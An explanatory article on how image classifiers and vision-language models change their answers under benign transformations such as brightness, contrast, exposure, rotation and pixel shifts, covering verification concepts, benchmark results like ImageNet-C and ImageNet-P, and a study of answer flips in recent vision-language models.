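# Brittleness of neural networks under benign image transformations, and the case for proving specific properties

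## What is a benign image transformation, and what would a proof about one say?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one answer from a fixed list, such as "aircraft" or "person". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on example pictures. Since the 2010s, researchers have documented networks that change their answer when a picture becomes slightly brighter or shifts by a pixel, although a person would see the same thing. Changes like these are called benign transformations: they are realistic and do not change the correct answer. A network is brittle if such changes often alter its answer.

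One way to look for brittleness is to alter many images and check whether the network's answers change. Another is to prove mathematically that a given network's answer on a given image stays the same under every setting of a transformation. Both methods need an exact description of what the network computes and what the transformation does.

### Images, scores and margins

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses the common scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard practice data set, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel.

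A classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The computation runs in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Without such a function, the layers would collapse into a single set of weighted sums. The ReLU makes the scores follow straight lines that bend wherever an inner sum crosses zero. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines a small industrial network for the aircraft manufacturer Airbus. The network has roughly 8,000 ReLU units and sorts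 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person, or no object.

The margin is the score of the class the network chose for the original image minus the highest score of any other class. If the network chose "vehicle" for the original, it also chooses "vehicle" for an altered copy as long as the margin on that copy is positive. If the margin is negative, the answer has changed, which is called a flip.

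An invented network for images of three pixels is enough to show all this at work. Take the image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and two classes, A and B, with these scores:

- score A = x₃ − x₁
- score B = 8 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5) − 16 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.65)

The pixels sum to 1.5, so both ReLU terms are zero and class B scores 0. Class A scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the network classifies the image as A with a margin of 0.6.

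### Brightness, contrast, gamma and exposure

Each of these transformations has a transformation parameter, a number that sets its strength.

A brightness change adds the same value b to every pixel, so a pixel x becomes x + b. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a reference value m, often the mean of the image, by a factor c, so x becomes c(x − m) + m. When c is above 1, the light parts get lighter and the dark parts darker, and when c is below 1, every pixel moves towards m.

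A gamma change raises each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a positive power γ. Black (0) and white (1) stay the same, while the tones between them become lighter for γ below 1 and darker for γ above 1.

Exposure is the amount of light that reaches the sensor. Photographers measure it in stops, or EV (exposure value). Each additional stop doubles the light, so a shift of e stops multiplies it by 2^e. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used shifts of 0.45 to 0.65 EV in either direction to test vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The upward shifts add about 37 to 57 per cent more light. Cameras store pixel values in ordinary image files through a curve much like the gamma formula, so the values are not proportional to light, and multiplying them directly only approximates a change in exposure.

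Finally, no pixel can be darker than 0 or brighter than 1. Clipping sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. For the three-pixel image, the formulas give:

| Transformation | Setting | Resulting image |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.20, 0.50, 0.80) |
| Brightness | b = 0.1 | (0.30, 0.60, 0.90) |
| Contrast around m = 0.5 | c = 1.2 | (0.14, 0.50, 0.86) |
| Gamma | γ = 0.8 | (0.28, 0.57, 0.84) |
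| Exposure, applied directly to pixels | +0.5 EV | (0.28, 0.71, 1.00), the last clipped from 1.13 |

Papers define contrast changes differently, and what a proof covers depends on the definition. Elboher and colleagues scale contrast around a fixed mean value and do not clip the result in their formulas. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the pixel values directly and then clips them. Under this second definition, a 20 per cent contrast increase turns the example into (0.24, 0.60, 0.96), which is brighter throughout, whereas scaling around the mean darkens the first pixel. Two results about "contrast up to 20 per cent" can therefore cover different sets of images. A proof about unclipped values also does not automatically carry over to the clipped image that a camera would record.

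### Benign changes, corruptions and attacks

Whether a transformation is benign depends on its strength as well as its formula. Setting c = 0 in the contrast formula turns the example into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a flat grey from which nobody could recover the original. Adding b = 0.9 and clipping turns all three pixels white. Both changes destroy the information that the right answer depends on, so a network that fails on them has not shown brittleness under benign transformations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity each, and note that a common corruption can be "benign or destructive" depending on its severity. Deciding where the benign range ends requires a judgement about human vision and the task. For example, a shift that is harmless for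 telling a lorry from a person may hide a faint shadow on an X-ray.

An adversarial example differs from a benign transformation in how it is produced. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers to define it as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, though he notes that the field has no agreed definition. In the best-known kind, the attacker may alter every pixel separately by a tiny amount, choosing the changes to suit the particular network. The result can look identical to the original, so it resembles a benign change in appearance, but changes in weather or camera settings are not chosen pixel by pixel to make a particular network err.

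Hendrycks and Dietterich turn these distinctions into separate measurements. They measure the network's average accuracy over a set of corruptions. For small perturbations, such as shifting a picture sideways one pixel at a time, they measure how often the network's answer stays the same. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst alteration within a small size limit.

Suppose someone searches all brightness shifts between −0.1 and 0.1 for the one that lowers the margin most. This worst-case search lies between ordinary benign variation and an attack. The searcher tailors the shift to the network, as an attacker would, but a passing cloud could have produced any of the candidate images. Mohapatra and colleagues use the term "semantic adversarial attacks" here. The term fits the search method, but it misleads if it suggests that the failure requires an adversary, because a camera that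 runs all day may encounter the same shift without one.

### Local robustness as a specification

A specification is a precise statement of intended behaviour: for all inputs in this set, the output satisfies this condition. Albarghouthi calls the part about inputs the precondition and the part about outputs the postcondition. Local robustness is the specification that the answer stays the same for all allowed changes of one given image. For brightness it reads:

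for every b between −B and B, the margin on the image x + b is positive.

B is the largest shift allowed. The statement is "local" because it concerns a single picture x, so each additional picture needs its own proof.

The choice of input set also matters. Much of the literature uses the pixel-wise ball, the set of images in which every pixel may change independently by at most a fixed amount. Albarghouthi even defines a "slightly brighter or darker" image this way in his introductory example, with each pixel at most 0.1 from its original value. That set contains (0.3, 0.4, 0.9), where the outer pixels of our example are lighter and the middle one is darker, and no single b produces it. For three pixels, the ball is a cube and the brightness changes form one diagonal line through it. For the 1,024 pixels of the Airbus images, the ball has 1,024 dimensions, but the brightness changes still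 form a line. A proof for the whole ball covers brightness changes up to the same size, but it proves far more than a claim about brightness requires, and a violation somewhere in the ball may have nothing to do with brightness.

In the three-pixel network, local robustness to contrast changes around m = 0.5 is easy to prove. These changes leave the sum of the pixels at 1.5, so class B keeps its score of 0, while class A scores 0.6c. The margin is therefore at least 0.48 for every c between 0.8 and 1.2, so the network assigns class A to all of the infinitely many images in that range.

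Brightness turns out differently. A shift of b leaves the score of class A at 0.6 but adds 3b to the sum of the pixels:

| b | Score A | Score B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Class B scores highest for every b between 0.025 and 0.075, so the specification with B = 0.1 is false. One counterexample, an allowed input that violates the specification, is b = 0.05. Testing only the two extremes and the original would miss this, because all three have the same comfortable margin.

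How much this failure matters depends on what one wants from the network. If all shifts in the range are equally likely, the answer holds for three quarters of them. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue that training for the worst case can be too conservative and reduces ordinary performance, and they propose requiring robustness to most changes rather than all. That is reasonable where errors do little harm, but it gives no assurance about the remaining quarter, and outdoor light may not follow the distribution the designer assumed.

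### What a test shows and what a proof shows

A test shows what the network does only at the points tried, while a proof covers every point in the range. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, describe the two as separate activities and observe that engineers of reliable systems typically do both.

Testing on a finer grid does not by itself rule out failures between the tested points. Mohapatra and colleagues imagine rotating a picture through 90 degrees in a million steps. Even if the network's answer holds at 30 degrees and again at 30.00009 degrees, it could fail at an angle in between. Testing can rule out failures when a transformation has finitely many settings, because every one can be tried. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, known for the remark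 in its title, allowed that a function with finitely many inputs can be tested exhaustively. Mohapatra and colleagues did this for shifts by whole pixels, where trying every case amounts to a proof. Brightness changes to a stored image with 256 grey levels could be checked the same way, since shifting by whole levels, up to 25 either way, gives only 51 settings. Exhaustive testing becomes hopeless when parameters vary continuously, or when several of them combine and the number of cases multiplies.

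For those cases one needs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification or to find an input that violates it. A verifier is sound if every specification it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a violation.

Definitions vary slightly between authors. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines a complete method as one that never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where one exists. A useless program that always reports "proved" would meet this definition, so completeness is worth having only together with soundness. Soundness is not enough on its own either, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

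Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete because they save time by working with rough limits instead of exact values. In the contrast example, suppose a program records only the range of each pixel as c runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The first pixel lies between 0.14 and 0.26, the second stays at 0.5, and the third lies between 0.74 and 0.86. These ranges leave out the fact that the outer pixels move in opposite directions by equal amounts. They allow the pixels to sum to 1.62, class B to score 0.96, and class A to score as little as 0.48, so the program cannot rule out a negative margin. It returns "unknown", although the specification is true and has a two-sentence proof. An "unknown" from an incomplete verifier is therefore not evidence that the network is brittle.

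### The same answer and the right answer

A network can be robust without being correct, because robustness only requires it to give the transformed image the same label it gave the original, whether or not that label is true. For example, a network that labels every image "vehicle" is useless as a classifier, but it is robust to every transformation.

Stability and correctness can also diverge in measurements. Jung and colleagues count a flip whenever a model departs from its first answer, even if that answer was wrong, because a change of brightness can turn an error into a correct answer by luck, and accuracy may then rise even though the model is unstable. In the Airbus study, the network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and Elboher and colleagues checked robustness only for those. For any of the other 197, a successful proof would have shown that the transformation does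 not change the network's wrong answer.

*Generate and Verify* (2020) also objects to local robustness as a goal because robustness around a few pictures does not show on what kinds of images the network is likely to be right in general. A proof of correctness on all images would be better, but nobody knows how to state that property. As Albarghouthi points out, there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, and people train networks for such tasks precisely because they cannot write one down. Local robustness avoids this problem by using the label of a single picture. If a person has confirmed that the original answer is right, and the transformation is benign over the whole range, then an unchanged answer is correct everywhere in that range. The usual summary figure, certified accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier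 has also proved robustness to a stated set of changes.

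## Which small changes have altered the predictions of image classifiers?

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published many cases of a small change to an image altering a network's output. The reported failure rates are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how the experimenter picks the transformation's setting. For the three-pixel network described above, picking a brightness shift at random between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a failure rate of 25 per cent, testing only the two extremes gives 0 per cent, and searching the range thoroughly gives 100 per cent.

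A random test can also become a search for failures if it tries several shifts per image and counts a failure when any of them changes the prediction. With ten random shifts, this image would count as a failure about 94 per cent of the time. Readers therefore need to know both the number of settings tried per image and the width of the range to interpret a published failure rate.

### Driving networks in changing light

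In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. According to press reports, the camera had not distinguished the white trailer from the bright sky. Nobody can replay the crash with a slightly darker sky, so we can't tell from it whether a small change of light would have altered the outcome. Tests on stored images can vary only the light, and two research teams with several members in common built programs to run such tests.

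The first program, described in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), works without being given the right answer for any image. It takes several networks that do the same job, starts from an image on which they agree, and alters it until one network disagrees with the others. For driving, the team trained three networks that turn a picture from a windscreen camera into a steering angle. All three were variants of a design by the chip maker Nvidia, and the camera recordings came from a self-driving contest run by the online teaching company Udacity.

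Suppose all the networks put an image in class c. The program picks one of them, network j, and tries to increase this quantity:

(sum of the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ · (network j's score for c) + λ₂ · (output of one inactive unit)

The first two terms push network j away from the agreed answer and keep the other networks on it. The third term activates a part of the network that earlier test images had not activated, so that the program does not keep finding the same weakness. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The program computes the gradient, which shows how the quantity would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the quantity, and repeats this until the networks disagree.

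Without further limits, this procedure would change each pixel separately, as an attacker does. Pei and colleagues therefore add a lighting rule, which averages the gradient over the whole image and brightens or darkens the image depending on the sign of the average.

In the paper's leading example, a network correctly steers left for one image and steers right, towards a guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. From 2,000 starting images, the program found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three driving networks. It found between 1,969 and 1,996 for each of three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large standard benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

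These numbers show that a uniform change of brightness can make the networks disagree on almost any picture, but not how often ordinary changes of light would do so, because the program searched for each shift and the lighting rule doesn't limit its total size. A disagreement also shows only that at least one network is probably wrong, and the method misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues warn that the number of disagreements is a poor measure for images, since tiny edits to an image that causes one disagreement produce many more with the same cause.

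Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used mostly fixed settings instead. They tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which came second, third and sixth in the Udacity contest. They brightened each image by adding 10, 20 and so on up to 100 to its pixel values, or between 4 and 39 per cent of the usual range of 0 to 255. To raise the contrast, they multiplied the pixel values by factors from 1.2 to 3.0. They also blurred, shifted, rotated, enlarged and sheared the images, and added rain and fog with Photoshop.

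Some of these settings are hardly small. With a contrast factor of 3, clipping turns every pixel above a third of full brightness white.

A steering angle has no single correct value, so Tian and colleagues had to decide how large a deviation counts as an error. They counted one when

(human driver's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² > λ · (the network's mean squared error on the original images)

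The main results use λ = 5. The angles are fractions of the maximum of 25 degrees, and the networks' mean squared errors on the original images were between 0.05 and 0.10. An output therefore counts as an error when it is off by more than about 12.5 to 18 degrees, depending on the network.

They then left out any simple transformation setting that changed the mean squared error over all images by more than 0.03. The reason is that a large rotation, for example, may change the correct steering angle itself. But this filter also removes settings that are harmless to a person and confuse the network on many images at once. The remaining counts include these:

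| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | none |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Shift | 21 | 35 | none |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |

The total over all changes was 6,339, and nearly two thirds of it came from fog on Rambo. Tian and colleagues did not apply their filter to rain and fog, so an effect that disrupted Rambo's predictions in general could add thousands of cases. The totals also depend strongly on λ. For the simple transformations, the count falls from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

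How well a network handles one change is a poor guide to how well it handles another. Added brightness produced errors in all three networks, but added contrast produced none in Rambo, and rain produced far more errors in Chauffeur than in the other two.

The researchers inspected the reported errors by eye and judged the network's output safe in 130 of the 6,339 cases. The check is useful, although they were judging their own program and describe the exercise as subjective. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), by members of the same group, also reports thousands of violations in fifteen vision systems, five of them commercial services.

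### ImageNet-C: fixed corruptions at five strengths

Error counts allow a fair comparison between networks only if every network is tested on the same altered images and the choice of images doesn't depend on the network under test. ImageNet-C, a test set of corrupted images by Hendrycks and Dietterich, meets both conditions. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as heavy compression. Brightness is in the weather group because it varies with daylight, and contrast is in the digital group. Each corruption is applied at five levels, which gives 75 altered versions of the ImageNet validation images. Networks may not be trained on these altered images.

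The paper doesn't give numerical values for the five brightness and contrast levels, but they are in the accompanying code. It describes the overall range of corruptions as "negligible to pulverizing". The error rates of AlexNet, the 2012 network used as the baseline, indicate the strengths indirectly. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5 per cent of the clean images. Averaged over the five levels, its error rises to 56.5 per cent under brightness changes and 85.3 per cent under contrast changes, so the contrast levels are evidently much harsher.

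Since some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by AlexNet's:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates over the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five levels)

Each result is a percentage of AlexNet's error, so AlexNet always scores 100. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

A network can lower its mCE by making fewer mistakes on all images, including clean ones. A second measure, the relative mCE, compares how much corruption increases the network's error with how much it increases AlexNet's. It subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing.

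The contrast results for ResNet-50, a widely used design from 2015, illustrate both measures. Its corruption error is 71, which means that its actual error rate is 71 per cent of AlexNet's 85.3 per cent, or about 61 per cent. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9 per cent of the clean images, so the contrast changes raise its error rate by about 37 percentage points. They raise AlexNet's by about 42, and the ratio of the two increases is a little under 0.9.

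The next table compares these two networks with VGG-19, another common design. The last two columns give average error rates over the five levels, calculated from the published ratios.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE | Error under brightness changes | Error under contrast changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 57% | 85% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 38% | 68% |
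| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 32% | 61% |

The mCE improved steadily, but the relative mCE did not. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for brightness and contrast alone. ResNet-50's relative scores for these are 62 and 89, so it lost less accuracy than AlexNet did. Its average is poor because of other corruptions, such as local stretching of the image (146) and compression (132). The conclusion doesn't fit larger networks either. ResNeXt-101, the best network in the comparison, had a relative mCE of 80.1 and an mCE of 62.2. The discussion of whether training removes the problem covers later scores on this test set.

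Hendrycks and Dietterich call the networks of the time "decidedly subhuman", citing an experiment by Dodge and Karam (2017) in which people did better than networks on noisy and blurred images, even after the networks had trained on such images. People can presumably recognise nearly everything at the mildest levels of distortion, but this is doubtful for some images at the harshest levels. The published averages include both, so ResNet-50's 61 per cent error under contrast changes is not a failure rate for benign changes only.

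### ImageNet-P: very small steps

The companion test set, ImageNet-P, concerns changes that are small beyond dispute. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In a brightness sequence, every frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before, and in a shift sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The measure is the flip probability:

flip probability = (neighbouring pairs of frames with different answers) / (all neighbouring pairs of frames)

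This differs slightly from the flip defined earlier, because each frame is compared with the previous frame rather than the original. A network that changes its prediction once and keeps the new one has one flip, while one that switches back and forth between two predictions has a flip at every change. For noise, where the frames do not build on each other, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean image.

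Dividing a network's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and the average over ten kinds of change is the mean flip rate. ResNet-50 scored 58.0 and ResNeXt-101 scored 43.2, where AlexNet again has 100. So by 2019 the better networks changed their answers about half as often as AlexNet. For four of the changes, the actual probabilities per step are as follows, with the last column computed from the two before it:

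| Change | AlexNet, flip probability | ResNet-50, flip rate | ResNet-50, flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.9% | 62 | 3.0% |
| Sideways shift | 11.0% | 44 | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52 | 6.8% |
| Change of scale | 23.5% | 48 | 11.3% |

ResNet-50's prediction has a 3 per cent chance of changing at each brightness step, so over 30 steps it changes an average of 0.9 times per photograph. Over 30 one-pixel shifts, the average is about 1.5 times. Some photographs may account for many of these changes and others for none.

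Of the results from this period, these come closest to showing brittleness under plainly benign changes, because nobody searched for shifts that would alter the prediction, and a one-pixel shift leaves the picture as clear as before. The test does not measure how serious the changes in prediction are, since a change from one breed of dog to a similar one counts as much as a change from a dog to a lorry.

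### Shifts and rotations

The ImageNet-P figures show that shifting an image can change a convolutional network's prediction. Many people had expected these networks to cope well with shifts, because they apply the same small filter at every position in the image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) examines this weakness, and Hendrycks and Dietterich cite it as evidence that human vision is more robust than these systems.

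In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) searched for the rotation and shift of a given image that most harmed a classifier's prediction. They found that leading classifiers were vulnerable to these changes and that training on additional rotated and shifted images helped relatively little.

DeepXplore searches for damaging images by following the gradient, which usually works for changes that alter each pixel separately. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient-based methods cannot reliably find the worst case. A gradient search that finds no harmful rotation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

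The size of the effect depends on the experiment. In *TSS*, a paper on proving robustness, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) summarise Engstrom and colleagues' results as a degradation of 40 to 99 per cent across three data sets. But in their own tests on ImageNet, they found a single rotation or change of scale "too weak to attack even an undefended model". Combining these with other changes did more damage. The two findings are compatible if much of the harm comes from combining a rotation with a shift, which provides more settings to search.

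Rotations may also look odder to a person than brightness changes do. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, object that rotated images may look unnatural because of tilted objects and the black borders that rotation leaves at the edges. A person would still name the object, but the network may be reacting to the borders as well as the angle.

### The origin of two high attack rates

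Li and colleagues motivate their work with two success rates that they appear to have misattributed to brightness and contrast attacks. They write that such attacks succeed on 91.6 per cent of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on 71 to 100 per cent in ImageNet.

Hosseini and Poovendran changed the colours of images. Their method describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (how bright it is). It shifts the hue of all pixels by one amount and the saturation by another, and leaves the value unchanged.

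The program tried up to 1,000 random colour shifts per image and stopped at the first that changed the network's prediction. The hue could move anywhere on the colour wheel. The saturation stayed fixed on the first try, and the permitted change in saturation grew with each later try until it covered nearly the whole scale.

Under this treatment, accuracy fell from 93.6 to 5.7 per cent for an ordinary network, and from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent for a network whose training had made it resistant to small changes of individual pixels. The 91.6 per cent is apparently 100 minus 8.4, in which case it includes the 12.7 per cent of images that the second network got wrong without any change.

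A single random change of hue fooled the ordinary network on just over 14 per cent of images, and the far higher final rate came from repeating the attempt up to 1,000 times. Hosseini and Poovendran judge that the object remains recognisable in their altered images. This is plausible for ships and horses, but everyday changes in lighting don't turn a horse green.

The second figure, 71 to 100 per cent, is attributed to Hendrycks and Dietterich. In their main comparison of seven networks, the contrast scores run from 71 for ResNet-50 to 100 for AlexNet. These scores are corruption errors, which are measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so AlexNet would score 100 even if it made hardly any mistakes. The actual error rates under contrast changes run from about 61 to 85 per cent. They include images that the networks misclassify anyway, and nobody searched for contrast settings that would cause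 errors.

Li and colleagues also ran their own experiment on brightness, in which random changes of up to 40 per cent in either direction reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier from 74.4 to 21.8 per cent. This is far lower than the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which averaged about 68 per cent over five levels of brightness.

Two differences may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues did not clip the altered pixel values, so some of their inputs contain values that an ordinary image file cannot hold. They also call the random changes an attack, which may mean that they tried several settings per image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them caused an error, as Hosseini and Poovendran did with colours. That would make the drop much larger than a single random change would.

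The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Change | How the settings came about | Would people give the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues, *DeepXplore* | Brightness | Search by gradient, with no stated maximum | Yes for slight shifts; the method includes no human check |
| Tian and colleagues | Brightness, contrast, blur, geometry, rain, fog | Mostly fixed settings, some random combinations | Mostly; the researchers rejected 130 of 6,339 reported errors |
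| Engstrom and colleagues | Rotation and shift | Search for the worst case | Usually, though rotated images can look unnatural |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, ImageNet-C | 15 corruptions | Fixed, five levels | Yes at mild levels, doubtful at the harshest |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, ImageNet-P | Ten kinds of very small step | Fixed sequences | Yes |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Hue and saturation | Search, up to 1,000 random tries | Yes for the object, though the colours can be unnatural |
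| Li and colleagues | Brightness up to 40 per cent | Random attack, without clipping | Probably for most images; strong shifts can wash out detail |

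## Do current vision-language models still change their answers?

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, vision-language models write out their answers, often after several sentences of reasoning. They can do far more, but small changes in lighting still alter some of their answers.

In September 2026, Jung and colleagues published VISFLIP, a procedure for measuring how often this happens. They took illustrated physics questions from M3CoT, a collection of problems that need several steps of reasoning, and applied the exposure shifts of 0.45 to 0.65 EV described earlier to the illustrations. They tested two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and two smaller models that anyone can download, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

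| Model | Correct on the original pictures | Questions with a flip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

### Fifteen chances per question

Each question got up to 15 random exposure shifts, and the flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changed under at least one of them. For GPT-5.5 the rate was 9.6 per cent, or 41 of about 430 questions. This is not the chance that a single shift changes an answer.

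The published rate does bound that chance. A single shift would change 0.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers if each of the 41 questions flipped on only one of its 15 shifts, and 9.6 per cent if each flipped on all 15. For Gemma-3-12B, the range is 4 to 62 per cent.

Gemma's true figure is probably well above the minimum. Jung and colleagues also searched for pairs of altered pictures, one that changed the model's answer and one that did not. When a search on the physics questions succeeded, it had needed only about five altered pictures on average for Gemma and nine for Qwen. (These searches also included changes of colour balance and image compression.)

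The rates also depend on the task. Exposure shifts changed Qwen's answers to 19 per cent of questions about robot scenes and Gemma's to 26 per cent. On medical images, rotations of 1.5 to 4 degrees changed their answers to 57 and 63 per cent of questions, respectively.

### Would the answers have changed anyway?

A vision-language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software either takes the most probable one or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same picture and question may produce different answers.

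Jung and colleagues ran Qwen and Gemma without random sampling. When they repeated one complete experiment, all 1,040 outputs were identical. So when either model changes its answer, the altered image caused the change.

For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, they report no repeated queries with the unchanged picture. This matters because even rare random variation adds up over 15 queries. Suppose that each new query about the unchanged picture has a probability q of producing a different answer from the first one. The chance of at least one different answer in 15 queries is then

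1 − (1 − q)¹⁵

With q = 0.67 per cent, this comes to 9.6 per cent. So if GPT-5.5 gave a different answer from its first about once in 150 queries, it would reach its published flip rate without any change in exposure. Claude Opus 4.8 would reach its published rate if it did so about once in 60 queries.

The missing baseline could be measured by asking each model 15 more times about every unchanged picture and counting the questions on which the answer varies. Only the excess over that count would be an effect of exposure. Until someone measures this baseline, 9.6 and 21.7 per cent are best read as upper estimates of the effect in this test.

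Of GPT-5.5's 41 flips, 31 were on questions that also flipped Qwen, whereas about 20 would be expected if the two were unrelated. Claude's flips also overlapped with Qwen's. The overlap suggests that some questions are fragile for many models, but it does not show how much of the variation comes from the lighting. A question that is a close call for one model is likely to be a close call for another, so random variation would also cause flips on the same questions.

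### The words at which the answers diverge

Jung and colleagues could trace how a flip develops in the two open models. In one example, Qwen wrote the same text for the original picture and an altered copy until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. The two texts then reached different answers. Either phrase was reasonable, so a reader would have noticed nothing wrong at that point.

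To find where the answers diverge, the researchers gave the model the same preceding text with both pictures and recorded where the most probable next token differed. For the altered picture, the gap between the two highest probabilities was below 0.3 for 93.0 per cent of the tokens that differed, against 11.7 per cent of the others. Answers therefore diverge mostly where the two most likely continuations are close in probability, and a slight change in the picture can reverse their order.

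Even tokens with a gap below 0.3 differed only about one time in five, because the analysis covered far more tokens that did not differ (88,071) than tokens that did (2,775).

Jung and colleagues used these gaps in a remedy called FLIPDIR, which adjusts the model's internal numbers while it writes. First they collect pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original and a copy that changed the answer. For every pair, they record how the list of numbers inside one layer of the network differs between the two. They then compute the eight directions that best summarise these differences. When the model later answers a new question, the program removes part of its current internal state h along those directions:

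h′ = h − α · (the part of h that lies along the eight directions)

The constant α is 0.5 or 1, depending on the model and the transformation. The program starts this correction when the probability gap falls below 0.3 and stops when the gap rises above 0.7.

Across nine combinations of task and transformation, the method restored the original answer in 45 to 67 per cent of flipped cases for Qwen and 44 to 56 per cent for Gemma. It also changed answers that had been stable. These are the results for exposure shifts on the physics questions:

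| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers restored | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| Answers kept on altered pictures that had not caused a flip | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| Answers kept on the original pictures | 87.4% | 70.2% |

If the rates in the table hold for altered pictures in general, FLIPDIR restores more of Qwen's original answers than it disturbs only when more than about 16 per cent of altered pictures cause a flip. For Gemma, the threshold is about 38 per cent.

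The method restores a model's original answer even when that answer was wrong, and it needs separate preparation for each model and transformation. Because it works on a model's internal numbers, outside users cannot apply it to GPT-5.5 or Claude.

### Shifts of a few pixels and reworded questions

Shifting a picture sideways can also change a model's answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a photograph showed two monarch butterflies. The model answered yes, but it answered no after they shifted the photograph two pixels to the left.

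Their main test used eight sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels for each image. Columns of pixels that left the picture on one side reappeared on the other. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran a similar test on a newer model, again with eight shifts per image. Because both groups report the share of altered copies as well as the share of images, the effect of repeated tries is visible:

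| Model | Study | Altered copies with a flip | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani and colleagues | 6% | 17% |

GPT-4o's changes of answer were concentrated on a minority of images. At least one of the eight shifts changed its answer on 19 per cent of images, and on those images three or four shifts did so on average. If every shift had an independent 8 per cent chance of changing the answer, about 49 per cent of images would have had at least one change.

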